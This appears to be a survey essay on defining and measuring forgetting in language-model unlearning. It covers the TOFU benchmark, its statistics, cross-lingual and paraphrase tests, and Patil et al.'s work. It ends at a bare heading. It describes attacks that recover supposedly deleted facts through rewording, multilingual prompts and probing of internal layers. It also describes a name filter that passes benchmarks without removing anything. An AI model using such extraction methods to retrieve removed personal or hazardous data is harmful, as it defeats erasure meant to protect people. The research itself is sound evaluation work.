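# Worst-case and average-case definitions of forgetting in language model unlearning

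## What it means to say that a language model has forgotten something

Machine unlearning is the study of how to make a trained model lose something it learned in training. For a large language model, this may be a private person's address, the text of a novel or the steps for making a pathogen. Researchers disagree about what would show that the removal worked. Some ask the changed model typical questions and count how often it still gives the supposedly forgotten answer. Others look for the strongest attack they can find and count even one success against the model. The same model can do well on the first test and badly on the second, so the dispute is as much about what "forgotten" should mean as about how well the methods work.

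### How a language model holds a fact

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights on a huge body of text until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). After "The dog barked at the", for example, a trained model may give "cat" a higher probability than "moon". To write text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives, in principle, the same text every time. Under sampling it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so "Harry" may lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next. Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in a law-review article, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, that the model itself does not change between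 two such runs. Its weights fix the probabilities, and the text varies because the software draws tokens at random.

Even the engineers who trained a language model usually cannot say where in its weights a piece of information is stored, or exactly which information the model has retained, whereas one can locate the bits that encode a sentence in a text file. The engineers can observe the effect on the model's output probabilities. A model that has memorized a passage gives it so much more probability than the alternatives that it tends to produce the passage whole. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that lands on three 95 per cent of the time. Getting such material back out of a model is called extraction.

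A model can store a fact in its weights without storing a fixed wording of it. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a model will continue with "German". *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews a line of work that places such facts in the model's feed-forward layers, which behave somewhat like a key-value table that maps a name to its attributes. However, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced facts through two open models and found that recall usually depends on several layers, and that for most facts a second set of layers can also supply the answer. An edit that disables the usual layers may therefore leave others that can still supply it. This is one reason why a model's failure to answer a question is weak evidence that the fact is gone.

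### Reasons for removal, and the price of retraining

The oldest motive for unlearning is privacy. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, applies that right to the model as well as the training dataset when someone could extract personal data from the model. According to the guidance, this is generally the case for large language models trained on public sources.

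Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending copyright lawsuits over generative AI, most of them about training, and courts have begun to consider whether a model itself contains a copy of a work. A Munich court decided in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of the works it was trained on. Others want to remove dangerous knowledge that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which is the most ambitious aim. According to *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this kind of unlearning began as a protection against any adversary, including one who has the model's weights and can alter them.

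The surest way to remove data from a model is to train a new model without that data. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" of unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) keeps the phrase in quotation marks, for reasons explained below. Retraining discards all the earlier computation, which is expensive for a large model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released. Thousands of people may request removals from the same model. A developer could handle the requests in batches, but each batch would still require another full training run.

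It is unsettled whether anyone can demand full retraining. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some legal scholars find a basis for this demand in Article 17 of the GDPR, arguing that no other method has a proven guarantee, while the French regulator CNIL weighs the cost of retraining against the sensitivity of the data and would let a developer refuse in some cases.

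Most developers who want a model to unlearn something modify the model they already have. The usual method is a short period of further training with two competing aims, to remove the unwanted material and to preserve everything else. The simplest version reverses the usual training objective on the unwanted text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it.

The standard terms follow from this procedure. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) give them in symbols in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. Let $D$ be the training data. The forget set $D_f$ is the part that the model is supposed to lose, and the retain set $D_r$ is the rest. (Where the target is a list of facts with no known source in $D$, "forget set" means that list.) Training on all of $D$ produces the original model, which an unlearning method turns into the unlearned model. Training from scratch on $D_r$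 alone produces the retrained model, the reference for perfect removal. Some papers use other names. For example, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, call the original model the "base model" and the retrained model the "retain model".

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts, so two runs on identical data end with different weights, and there is no single correct retrained model. Exact unlearning therefore means that the method produces each possible set of weights with the same probability as retraining would. This is a much stronger property than agreement between two models on a list of prompts. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions of weights be close. A related idea, indistinguishability, requires that no permitted test can distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained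 one.

### Two goals under one name

*The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two goals of unlearning. Data-level unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain documents. Knowledge-level unlearning aims to remove a certain piece of knowledge, wherever the model learned it. Someone who never consented to the use of their medical file has a data-level complaint, and retraining without the file may fully resolve it. A biosecurity official who doesn't want a model to know how to make a toxin needs knowledge-level unlearning, because it doesn't matter to them which paper the model learned it from.

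Retraining achieves the first goal by definition but may do little for the second. A model can learn much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from encyclopedia articles and reviews without the books. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images under Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because people had shared their own photographs from places like Disney World. Developers could widen the forget set to cover such indirect sources, but it is unclear where they should stop. Bogen and colleagues note that removing Spiderman might require taking out comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

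Conversely, a developer can stop a model's answer from reaching the user without removing the data's influence on the weights, either by training the model to refuse the question or by putting a filter between the model and the user. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression, as opposed to removal. Suppression may be enough for some purposes, but it cannot count as data-level unlearning, however well it works.

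In practice, people often have to guess which data belongs in the forget set. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, observe that a person who asks a developer to stop a model from reproducing a song rarely knows which documents, quotations and near-duplicates in a trillion-token corpus support that behaviour. For knowledge-level requests, the forget set is therefore at best a sample of what should be removed.

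The meaning of a test result also depends on the goal. Suppose an unlearned model and a retrained model each reveal a fact to one questioner in fifty. The unlearning method fully meets the data-level goal, which counts only leakage beyond that of the retrained model, but both models fail the knowledge-level goal.

### Leakage, averages and maxima

Whatever the goal, we need a way to turn many observations into a verdict. The leakage $L(q, a, f, A)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the fact $f$ the answer $a$ reveals when the attacker $A$ asks the unlearned model the question $q$. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the answer contains the fact and 0 if it does not. An attacker here is anyone who asks, from a curious user with no special skill to a specialist who retrains the model on related text to bring the knowledge back, which researchers call relearning.

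A single value of $L$ is little evidence of whether a model has forgotten something. Anyone who proposes a standard for forgetting must combine the values over all four arguments, choosing either the average or the maximum for each.

| What varies | If one takes the average | If one takes the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Mean over typical phrasings | The phrasing that reveals the most |
| Sampled answer | Mean over random draws from the model | The most revealing of the permitted draws |
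| Fact | Mean over the forget set | The fact that leaks the most |
| Attacker | Mean over the people likely to ask | The strongest attacker in a stated class |

With four averages one has a pure average-case standard, and with four maxima a pure worst-case standard:

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\,L(q,a,f,A), \qquad L_{\text{worst}} = \max_{f}\,\max_{A}\,\max_{q}\,\max_{a}\,L(q,a,f,A).$$

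Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever the subscript names.

Average-case and worst-case leakage can differ widely. Suppose there are 1,000 ways of phrasing a request for a person's home address, and one always brings out the address while the other 999 never do. Leakage averaged over phrasings is 0.1 per cent, but worst-case leakage is 100 per cent.

Both figures are correct, but they matter to different people. An ordinary user who asks once, in whatever words come to mind, has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing the address, so for that user the model has more or less forgotten it. An attacker who can work through the list will have the address after at most 1,000 attempts, so the average is not a useful measure of the risk from this attacker. The person who lives at the address cares whether it gets out at all, which depends on who is asking and how often. If 1,000 strangers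 each ask once with a phrasing chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, about 63 per cent, even though none of them is an attacker.

A second model might instead reveal the address in one random draw out of a thousand, whatever the phrasing. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the way to extract the address is now to sample the same question repeatedly, because no phrasing works better than another. A standard that averages over draws and then takes the maximum over questions would give 100 per cent for the first model and 0.1 per cent for the second.

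The maximum over draws needs a cap on the number of draws, because a model that samples from its full range of probabilities has some tiny chance of producing almost any short string, including an address it never saw. Without a cap, nearly every model would score 100 per cent. Attackers also need limits, because one who types the address into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it will always succeed. A worst-case standard is therefore meaningful only with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and can access, and what resources the attacker has. The limit on those resources, for example a number of guesses, queries or training steps, is called the attack budget.

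The order of averaging and choosing the best style of question also matters. Suppose there are two facts and two styles of asking, and each style draws out a different fact. Choosing the best style for each fact and then averaging over the facts gives an extraction rate of 100 per cent, which describes an attacker who can tailor the question to each fact. Averaging over the facts for each style and then choosing the best style gives 50 per cent, which describes an attacker who must use one style for every fact.

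The idea of a family of measures is older than language models. *On the Measurement of Privacy as an Attacker's Estimation Error* (2011) placed average-case and worst-case privacy in one framework, and later papers have argued for each. *Information-theoretic metrics for Local Differential Privacy protocols* (2019), which studies methods that add random noise to people's data before anyone collects it, grants that worst-case guarantees are appealing because they always hold, but argues that when some loss of privacy is unavoidable, it is worth knowing how much the typical user loses. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) argues for worst-case measurement in the "fact" row of the table, because the most exposed record in a dataset is considerably easier to attack than a population-wide figure suggests, and a good average does not help the person whose record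 it is.

Most published standards for unlearning fall between a pure worst case and a pure average. One measure of memorization that Jia and colleagues describe takes the worst case over prompts and the average over texts. For each text in the forget set, it searches for the prompt most likely to make the model produce that text, then averages the results over the set. The standard in the survey by Xu and colleagues is closer to a pure worst case. An unlearned system passes only if the leftover influence stays below a threshold for every listed route, attack and time, although each measurement may itself be an average over samples.

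In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase in a set, and then report the average over facts. They use this strict test because they read privacy law as requiring that no one can recover the information at all. The CNIL's weighing of costs suggests a more lenient reading. The test is also weaker than their own reading would require, because it checks at most fifteen paraphrases per question. In the example of the 1,000 phrasings, fifteen chosen at random would include the one that reveals the address only 1.5 per cent of the time.

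## Judging by typical questions: the TOFU benchmark and what rewording does to its verdicts

An average-case standard needs a set of questions to average over. Many researchers now use the set from *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). The questions are about 200 fictional authors.

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each author. They fixed attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions in advance, because GPT-4 otherwise kept producing similar people with similar book titles. They then fine-tuned two existing models on all 4,000 pairs until the models could answer most of the questions. The task is to make a fine-tuned model forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people) and retain the rest. This imitates the case of a private person who appears in a single article in the training data,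 because Maini and colleagues expect most erasure requests to come from such people.

Inventing the authors has two advantages. Every fact about them has a single known source, so the experimenters know exactly what belongs in the forget set. Producing a retrained model is also practical. The original training data contained nothing about these authors, so the experimenters only need to go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning and fine-tune it again on the authors it should keep.

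### From an answer to a p-value

TOFU's main score depends on the probabilities that a model gives to prepared answers, so nobody has to read what the model writes. One question asks for the genre of an author called Carmen Montenegro, and the right answer is historical fiction. GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same style, for example that her genre is romance. The truth ratio compares them:

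$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is the paraphrased right answer, the $\hat a_i$ are the wrong answers and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents keep answers from scoring low just because they are long. If the right answer scores 0.8 and the wrong ones average 0.2, $R$ is 0.25. A model with no information about the author should assign right and wrong answers about the same probability, which puts $R$ near 1. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning on one exact wording may have inflated that wording's probability.

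The next step is to compute $R$ for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained model. This gives two lists of numbers. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at most $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the retrained model. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two samples, finds the largest gap between these two curves:

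$$D = \sup_x \,\lvert F_U(x) - F_R(x)\rvert, \qquad p \approx 2e^{-nD^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of questions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value the forget quality. A model passes if it is above 0.05, in which case the test has not distinguished the unlearned model from the retrained one.

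The test gives sensible results on models whose training history is known. Maini and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on 90, 95 and 99 per cent of the data, with the forgotten authors left out. The p-values on those authors ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. For a model fine-tuned on all the data, the p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$.

A pass is still weaker evidence than it may seem. It means only that the test found no difference, and a small test misses differences that a larger one would find. With the 40 questions of the smallest forget set, a gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.40, which passes comfortably. With the 400 questions of the largest, the same gap gives about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) makes the same point about statistical power, and every method in its comparison scored worse on the 5 per cent forget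 set than on the 1 per cent one.

The test also pools all the questions, so an unlearned model that matches the retrained one on most of them could reveal the answers to the rest and still pass. In the largest forget set, it could reveal 38 of the 400 answers, because 38 changed values can create a gap of at most 0.095, and a model fails only at about 0.096. In the smallest forget set, it could reveal 12 of the 40 answers. TOFU belongs with the average-case standards, even though its formula contains no average leakage, because each fact has a small, equal weight and a complete leak of one fact hardly changes the score.

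A model that produces gibberish can pass too, since it may assign similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers. Maini and colleagues therefore report a second score, model utility, which is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. This mean falls close to zero if any one of the nine does. They also acknowledge that a model can pass while its weights are far from those of any retrained model, so a pass does not establish approximate unlearning in the formal sense.

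An improved score is even weaker evidence of forgetting. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent, which reverses the training objective, to the 1 per cent forget set. Forget quality rose from about $10^{-21}$ to about $10^{-5}$, which is still far from a pass but looks like a lot of progress on a chart. The model still gave answers from the forget set word for word, for example that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When Cho and colleagues scored the original wording of the answers instead of the paraphrases, forget quality was far lower.

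### The case for an average

The alternatives to such a test require much more computation. Maini and colleagues mention a 2023 unlearning competition whose guidelines called for more than 500 copies of a model, some retrained and some unlearned, to estimate how the outputs vary at each data point. Producing that many copies of a large language model is impractical for routine testing. TOFU needs only one retrained model, and its creators ran all their experiments on two graphics processors.

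The test is also repeatable, because everyone who uses TOFU gets the same authors, split and questions. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) gives this as its advantage over free-form questioning. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) goes further by putting many methods and metrics into one framework, intended to help researchers test and improve the metrics as well as the methods. A shared benchmark also makes progress easier to see. None of the four methods in the original paper reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the smallest forget set, and one of the unlearned models answered a question about an author's career with "running running running". Within six months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the same forget set.

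The comparison with a retrained model matters because a model that never saw the forgotten data can still answer some questions correctly. It can often guess the language an author writes in from the author's name and birthplace, and some TOFU questions need only a yes or a no. If we count every correct answer as a leak, we blame the unlearning method for lucky guesses. The retrained model makes the same kind of guesses, so the comparison allows for them.

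Maini and colleagues chose a question-and-answer format because that is how most people use language models. Mean leakage is the right quantity for estimating the harm from ordinary use, since a worst-case figure, even one of 100 per cent, doesn't tell us how many disclosures to expect. If people ask 100,000 questions a month about someone the model should have forgotten, and mean leakage is 0.1 per cent, we should expect about 100 disclosures a month, however the leakage is spread over phrasings.

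One can also estimate an average from a sample. A few hundred questions drawn at random give the mean with a known margin of error. They give no upper limit on the worst case, because the sample may miss the one phrasing that extracts the information. This seems to me the best argument for average-case standards, but it holds only if the sampled questions resemble the ones people ask.

### Ordinary questions that change the verdict

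Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, collected 72 papers from 2024 on language model unlearning and found that 82 per cent judged success by one fixed set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should keep. TOFU and WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, together accounted for 31 per cent of the papers.

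Most unlearning papers do not state a threat model, so Thaker and colleagues assumed the weakest reasonable one. In it, the user means no harm and asks coherent English questions about the benchmark's topic. They ruled out access to the weights, automated prompt search and strings of nonsense characters, which left only ordinary variation in how people ask questions.

One of their changes was to put two TOFU questions into a single prompt, one about a forgotten author from Kazakhstan and one about a retained author from Ghana. The retrained model made something up about the first author and named the second correctly, as it should. A model unlearned by preference optimization, which trains it to reply that it doesn't know, refused to answer either question. A third system, ECO, uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten topics and then corrupts them before they reach the model.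 Its classifier labeled the whole prompt harmless, and the model named both authors. Across the benchmark, preference optimization and ECO both did much worse on questions about retained authors when these were paired with a question about a forgotten author. Gradient ascent, which looks weaker on the standard questions, was hardly affected. *BLUR* (2025) has since built a benchmark from combined questions of this kind.

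For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues also took general-knowledge questions that the model should still be able to answer and replaced one wrong option, chosen at random, with "SARS-CoV-2". The right option was still there, so the change should not matter. When they tested RMU, the unlearning method that came with WMDP, the unlearned model's accuracy dropped by 20 per cent in college biology and by 27 per cent overall, compared with 2 and 12 per cent for the original model.

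All language models are sensitive to wording, as the original model's own drop of 12 per cent confirms. But unlearning more than doubled the overall drop, so this general sensitivity cannot account for all of it. I think this comparison answers the objection better than the reply from Thaker and colleagues, who say that sensitivity to wording is a nuisance in most applications but can mean a breach of privacy here.

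They also removed words instead of adding them. On WMDP, ECO's classifier had separated hazardous from harmless questions perfectly. But the test software put a standard phrase naming the subject in front of every question, and the word "college" tended to appear in that phrase only for harmless questions. Without the phrase, the classifier was right 37 per cent of the time, worse than chance.

A filter that Thaker and colleagues wrote for TOFU shows most clearly how little it takes to pass the fixed questions. If the question or the answer contains the full name of a forgotten author, the filter replaces the answer with an apology. It blocked every question about forgotten authors in the two smaller forget sets and 99.7 per cent in the largest, where it missed a case that contained only a surname. It blocked no questions about the other authors. The filter removes nothing from the weights,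 and Thaker and colleagues note that it also fails TOFU's own criterion, because a retrained model would make up an answer instead of apologising.

Most of the measured damage in these experiments is to knowledge that the model should have kept. The figures for combined questions and for the "SARS-CoV-2" option show that unlearning damaged more of this knowledge than the benchmarks indicated, but not that forgotten facts came back. ECO's answer about the Kazakh author does show a forgotten fact coming back, but it is a single example, so we need other evidence to judge whether rewording has this effect.

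### The same questions in another script

Thaker and colleagues used only English. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) used TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, along with versions of the Hindi and Chinese questions in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples in each translated version and found that between 93 and 99 per cent preserved the facts.

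Lizzo and Heck used their own unlearning method, UNLEARN, which looks for the directions in the weights that encode the unwanted facts and subtracts them. They applied it to Llama 3, an open model from Meta, with the largest TOFU forget set. The table gives forget quality for each language in which the questions were asked. They set the pass mark at 0.1, stricter than the original benchmark's 0.05.

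| Language of the questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in native-script Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | $2.4 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.257 | 0.0017 |
| Italian | $8.8 \times 10^{-17}$ | 0.249 | $9.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Spanish | $4.3 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.197 | $4.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Hindi, Latin letters | $7.9 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.174 | 0.090 |
| Hindi, native script | $7.7 \times 10^{-17}$ | 0.040 | 0.154 |

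The model unlearned in English passes when tested in English, Italian, Spanish and romanized Hindi, but fails in Hindi written in Devanagari. The same Hindi words therefore get a different verdict depending on the script.

We can estimate the size of this failure by working back from the p-value to the gap $D$, since the test used 400 questions. In native-script Hindi, the gap was about 0.31 before unlearning and 0.10 afterwards, compared with 0.07 in English, so most of the forgetting carried over and the model narrowly missed the pass mark. Less carried over in the opposite direction, where unlearning in native-script Hindi reduced the gap for Italian questions only from 0.31 to about 0.19. Failing this test shows that the model's probabilities still differ measurably from those of a model that never saw the fact, but not how often the model would state a forgotten fact to someone who asks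 in Hindi.

The verdict can also depend on the pass mark. A rival method called FLAT scored between 0.069 and 0.084 on English questions in three models, so it fails at a pass mark of 0.1 but would pass at 0.05. The result in native-script Hindi after unlearning in English is a failure at either mark.

Lizzo and Heck call each way of reaching the same information an access path, and they propose three levels of evaluation. The lowest, in-distribution forgetting, is tested with the benchmark's own questions and is the usual practice today. For the second, access-path generalization, the evaluator changes the wording, language, script or medium but keeps the meaning. For the most demanding, adversarial recoverability, someone deliberately tries to extract the information, for example with specially written prompts or by relearning.

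Lizzo and Heck also consider the defence that a fixed benchmark is good enough when wider testing costs too much. They reply that the benchmark then supports only a claim of success on that benchmark, and that it cannot guarantee privacy if forgetting fails on even a single path. This is right, but some developers may need only the narrower claim. A company whose product accepts only English questions has little reason to worry about questions written in Devanagari. The reply also applies to any longer list of tests, which Lizzo and Heck accept when they write that no such evaluation can certify deletion.

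The language gap can be at least partly closed. In an earlier and broader study, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) unlearned the facts in every language but one and tested the model in the remaining language. The results improved for every language left out this way, and newer models did better than older ones. All of this concerns invented facts learned in a short fine-tuning run, and facts that appeared many times in pretraining may behave differently.

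### Scoring the worst paraphrase

Singh and colleagues worked with real facts. In symbols, their score, which takes the worst case over paraphrases and the average over facts, is

$$J_W = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\ \max_{q \in Q(f)} c(q),$$

where $F$ is the set of facts to forget, $Q(f)$ is the set of rewordings for the fact $f$, and $c(q)$ is 1 if the model answers $q$ correctly and 0 if it does not. Lower is better.

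A second language model decides whether each answer is correct. The usual alternative is ROUGE, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Singh and colleagues show that ROUGE can score a false sentence higher than a true one. Against the reference "The capital of France is Paris", the false sentence "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83, and the true sentence "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.5. Six people checked the language model's judgments on 360 answers and largely agreed with them.

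Their own dataset has 100 questions to forget, about little-known details of five historical events such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They used 15 paraphrases of each question and asked each paraphrase twice, once by itself and once after three answered questions about other subjects, which encourages a model to answer instead of refusing. Compared with asking one question per fact, these 30 attempts per fact raised the share of facts recovered by as much as 43 percentage points, for a model unlearned with RMU. The rise for the original model was 31 points.

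They repeated the exercise on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, with nine paraphrases per question. The table gives the percentage of facts each model got right.

| Model | One question per fact | Worst rewording ($J_W$) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1 | 78.6 | 17.5 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Direct preference optimization | 28.2 | 42.0 | 13.8 |
| Negative preference optimization | 24.4 | 50.4 | 26.0 |

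Rewording sharply changes the verdict on gradient difference, which adds a term to gradient ascent to protect the retain set. The method appears to have removed every fact when each is tested with one question, but more than a fifth of the facts can be recovered by rewording the questions. Users need no special skill to do this.

Any model does better with more attempts, so a rise in score after rewording is not in itself a sign of hidden knowledge. The original model's score rose by 17.5 points, even though nobody had tried to make it forget anything. The score after rewording is better evidence, provided the answers are hard to guess. Singh and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions in their own dataset for this reason. A model that knows nothing and guesses independently on each of 15 paraphrases of a yes-or-no question would be right at least once 99.997 per cent of the time, and $J_W$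 would count the fact as remembered. $J_W$ does not correct for guessing, whereas TOFU's comparison with a retrained model does.

The methods' ranking changed much less than their scores. When Singh and colleagues switched from ROUGE to $J_W$ on RWKU, only adjacent methods swapped places. A fixed set of questions may therefore be adequate for choosing between two methods, even if it greatly understates how much knowledge each leaves in the model.

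The returns from rewording also seem to diminish. When Singh and colleagues added fill-in-the-blank versions and hints to their own dataset, the score changed for only one of six unlearning methods, by one point. Their own method, JensUn, shows that the test can be passed. It trains the model to say "No idea", and it scored 0 per cent on that dataset and 6.1 per cent on the RWKU questions, with little loss in the general quality of the model's answers. Both findings come from ordinary rewordings, with one answer taken each time. An automated search may find prompts that no paraphrasing tool would produce, and Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, in *Leak@k*, found that models that seem to have forgotten under greedy decoding leak under sampling.

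### What rewording refutes

These experiments show that one fixed set of questions cannot stand for all typical questions. A typical user might ask about two authors at once, type in Devanagari, or phrase a question differently from GPT-4. If a model fails on such questions, the benchmark's average was taken over questions that don't represent typical use.

A defender of average-case standards can accept all of this and respond by averaging over a better sample, with more phrasings and languages, each weighted by how often people use it. Singh and colleagues themselves averaged over paraphrases on the retain set, because they wanted to know how well the model usually does. They took the maximum on the forget set because they read privacy law strictly. That reading is a view about what the person behind the data is owed, and the variation in scores across wordings does not establish it.

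Even $J_W$ is a maximum over at most 30 ordinary prompts. Applying it to an attacker without limits requires the further assumption that someone will search for the phrasing that works, and none of the questioners in these experiments did.

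## An attacker with a fixed number of guesses

An attacker who does search may produce a short list of possible answers instead of one. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) based an early worst-case definition of forgetting on such lists. They count a fact as deleted only if no attack on the model produces a list of $B$ candidates that includes the right answer, where $B$ is the attack budget. Earlier work had usually counted an extraction only when the first answer was right, which amounts to $B = 1$.

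Patil and colleagues describe three situations in which a list of candidate answers can do as much harm as a single answer. In the first, the attacker can check each guess, for example by trying passwords on an account. In the second, called parallel pursuit, the attacker acts on all the candidates at once, for example by harassing someone through every email address that might be theirs. In the third, the person whose data it is, or a regulator, already knows the right answer and wants to test whether it can still be extracted from the model. Someone who had asked for the removal of their work address would probably not be satisfied if an attack reliably put it on a list of ten.

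The number of guesses, $B$, depends on the situation. If a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, $B$ is five. For the harasser, the limit depends on the consequences of trying a wrong address, which are very minor. Nothing outside the test limits the data owner's guesses, so $B$ is a convention in that case.

The measure itself is simple. For $N$ facts with right answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, let $C_i$ be the list of $B$ candidates that an attack on the model $\mathcal{M}$ produces for fact $i$. The score is the share of facts whose right answer is on the list:

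$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B(\mathcal{M}) = \frac{\text{number of facts } i \text{ with } a_i \text{ in } C_i}{N}.$$

For each fact, the measure uses the most revealing of the attack's $B$ candidates, and the results are then averaged over facts. This covers only one attack, so a worst-case figure also requires taking the maximum over all attacks with the same budget.

A model with no knowledge at all would score a perfect zero. Patil and colleagues therefore state the aim of deletion as a trade-off:

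$$\arg\min_{\mathcal{M}^*}\ \text{AttackSuccess@}B(\mathcal{M}^*) + \lambda\,\text{Damage}(\mathcal{M}^*, \mathcal{M}).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the edited model, $\mathcal{M}$ is the original, and $\lambda$ is the weight on each unit of damage. They measured damage as the loss of accuracy on random other facts and on neighbouring facts, which share the deleted fact's relation and answer. They reported attack success and damage separately, because the right $\lambda$ depends on how harmful a leak and a lost fact are in a particular use.

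### Twenty candidates from GPT-J

The main experiments used GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion weights. Patil and colleagues took 587 facts from the CounterFact dataset and 454 from the zsRE dataset. All had one-token answers that GPT-J already gave correctly. The researchers deleted the facts one at a time by model editing, which changes a small part of the weights to alter the answer to a particular prompt. In the basic version, the edit trains the model to reply "dummy". These edits scored above 90 per cent on the usual measure of editing success.

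Two of the three attacks need access to the model's internal states. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and an attacker can translate the state after each layer into a ranking of possible next words. An answer that no longer appears in the final output may still rank high in the middle layers. One attack collects the top-ranked words from several layers, and the other collects the words whose probability changes most from one layer to the next. The third attack only needs to query the model, rewording the prompt and sampling several answers to each version.

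With 20 candidates, the attacks on internal states recovered up to 38 per cent of the "deleted" CounterFact answers, and rewording recovered 29 per cent. The highest recovery rate was 89 per cent, from an internal attack on zsRE with a different editing method.

Patil and colleagues then changed the edit's objective in three ways. The first defence lowers the probability of the right answer in the final output. The other two also act on the middle layers, where one pushes the answer out of the top ranks and the other makes all words about equally likely. The table gives the percentage of CounterFact answers recovered with 20 candidates after editing with ROME.

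| Aim of the edit | Top-ranked words | Largest changes | Rewording | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 37.7 |
| Make the answer improbable | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 25.4 |
| Push the answer out of the top ranks in middle layers | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Make all words about equally likely in middle layers | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 27.9 |

The last defence cuts the 38 per cent to 2.4 per cent but hardly affects the rewording attack. The defence that works on top ranks is weak even against the other attack on internal states. A defence aimed at rewording helped only when the attacker used the exact rewordings used in the edit, or when the edit was so aggressive that accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 28 percentage points.

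Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024) report the same figures in the conference version of their paper. In the preprint's introduction, they warn that the defences do worse on attacks they were not built for, while in the later introduction they stress that the defences do well on a second internal attack. The table supports both statements because the results vary by defence and attack.

A worst-case reading uses the last column, where equalising the middle layers loses its lead and making the answer improbable does about as well. The gap between them is 2.5 points, which could easily be chance with samples of 587 facts. On zsRE, however, equalising the middle layers is clearly better, with a highest rate of 18.5 per cent against 43.8 per cent for making the answer improbable.

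The trade-off formula can reorder the methods again. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 8.7 points when the edit made the answer improbable, by about 6.3 with either of the middle-layer defences, and by 3.8 with the "dummy" edit. If we put the last column and these losses into the formula, making the answer improbable scores best when $\lambda$ is below about 1, and the middle-layer defences score best between about 1 and 4. Above about 4, the "dummy" edit scores best, even though it leaks the most.

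These results are from 2023 and used a model that was already two years old. The same gap between attacks appeared on Llama 2, a newer model at the time. With the middle layers equalised, the internal attacks recovered less than 5 per cent and rewording recovered 53 per cent. For models that also accept images, Patil et al. (2024), in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, found that 15.7 per cent of combined image-and-text attacks still succeeded against the best defence.

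### What someone without the fact would score

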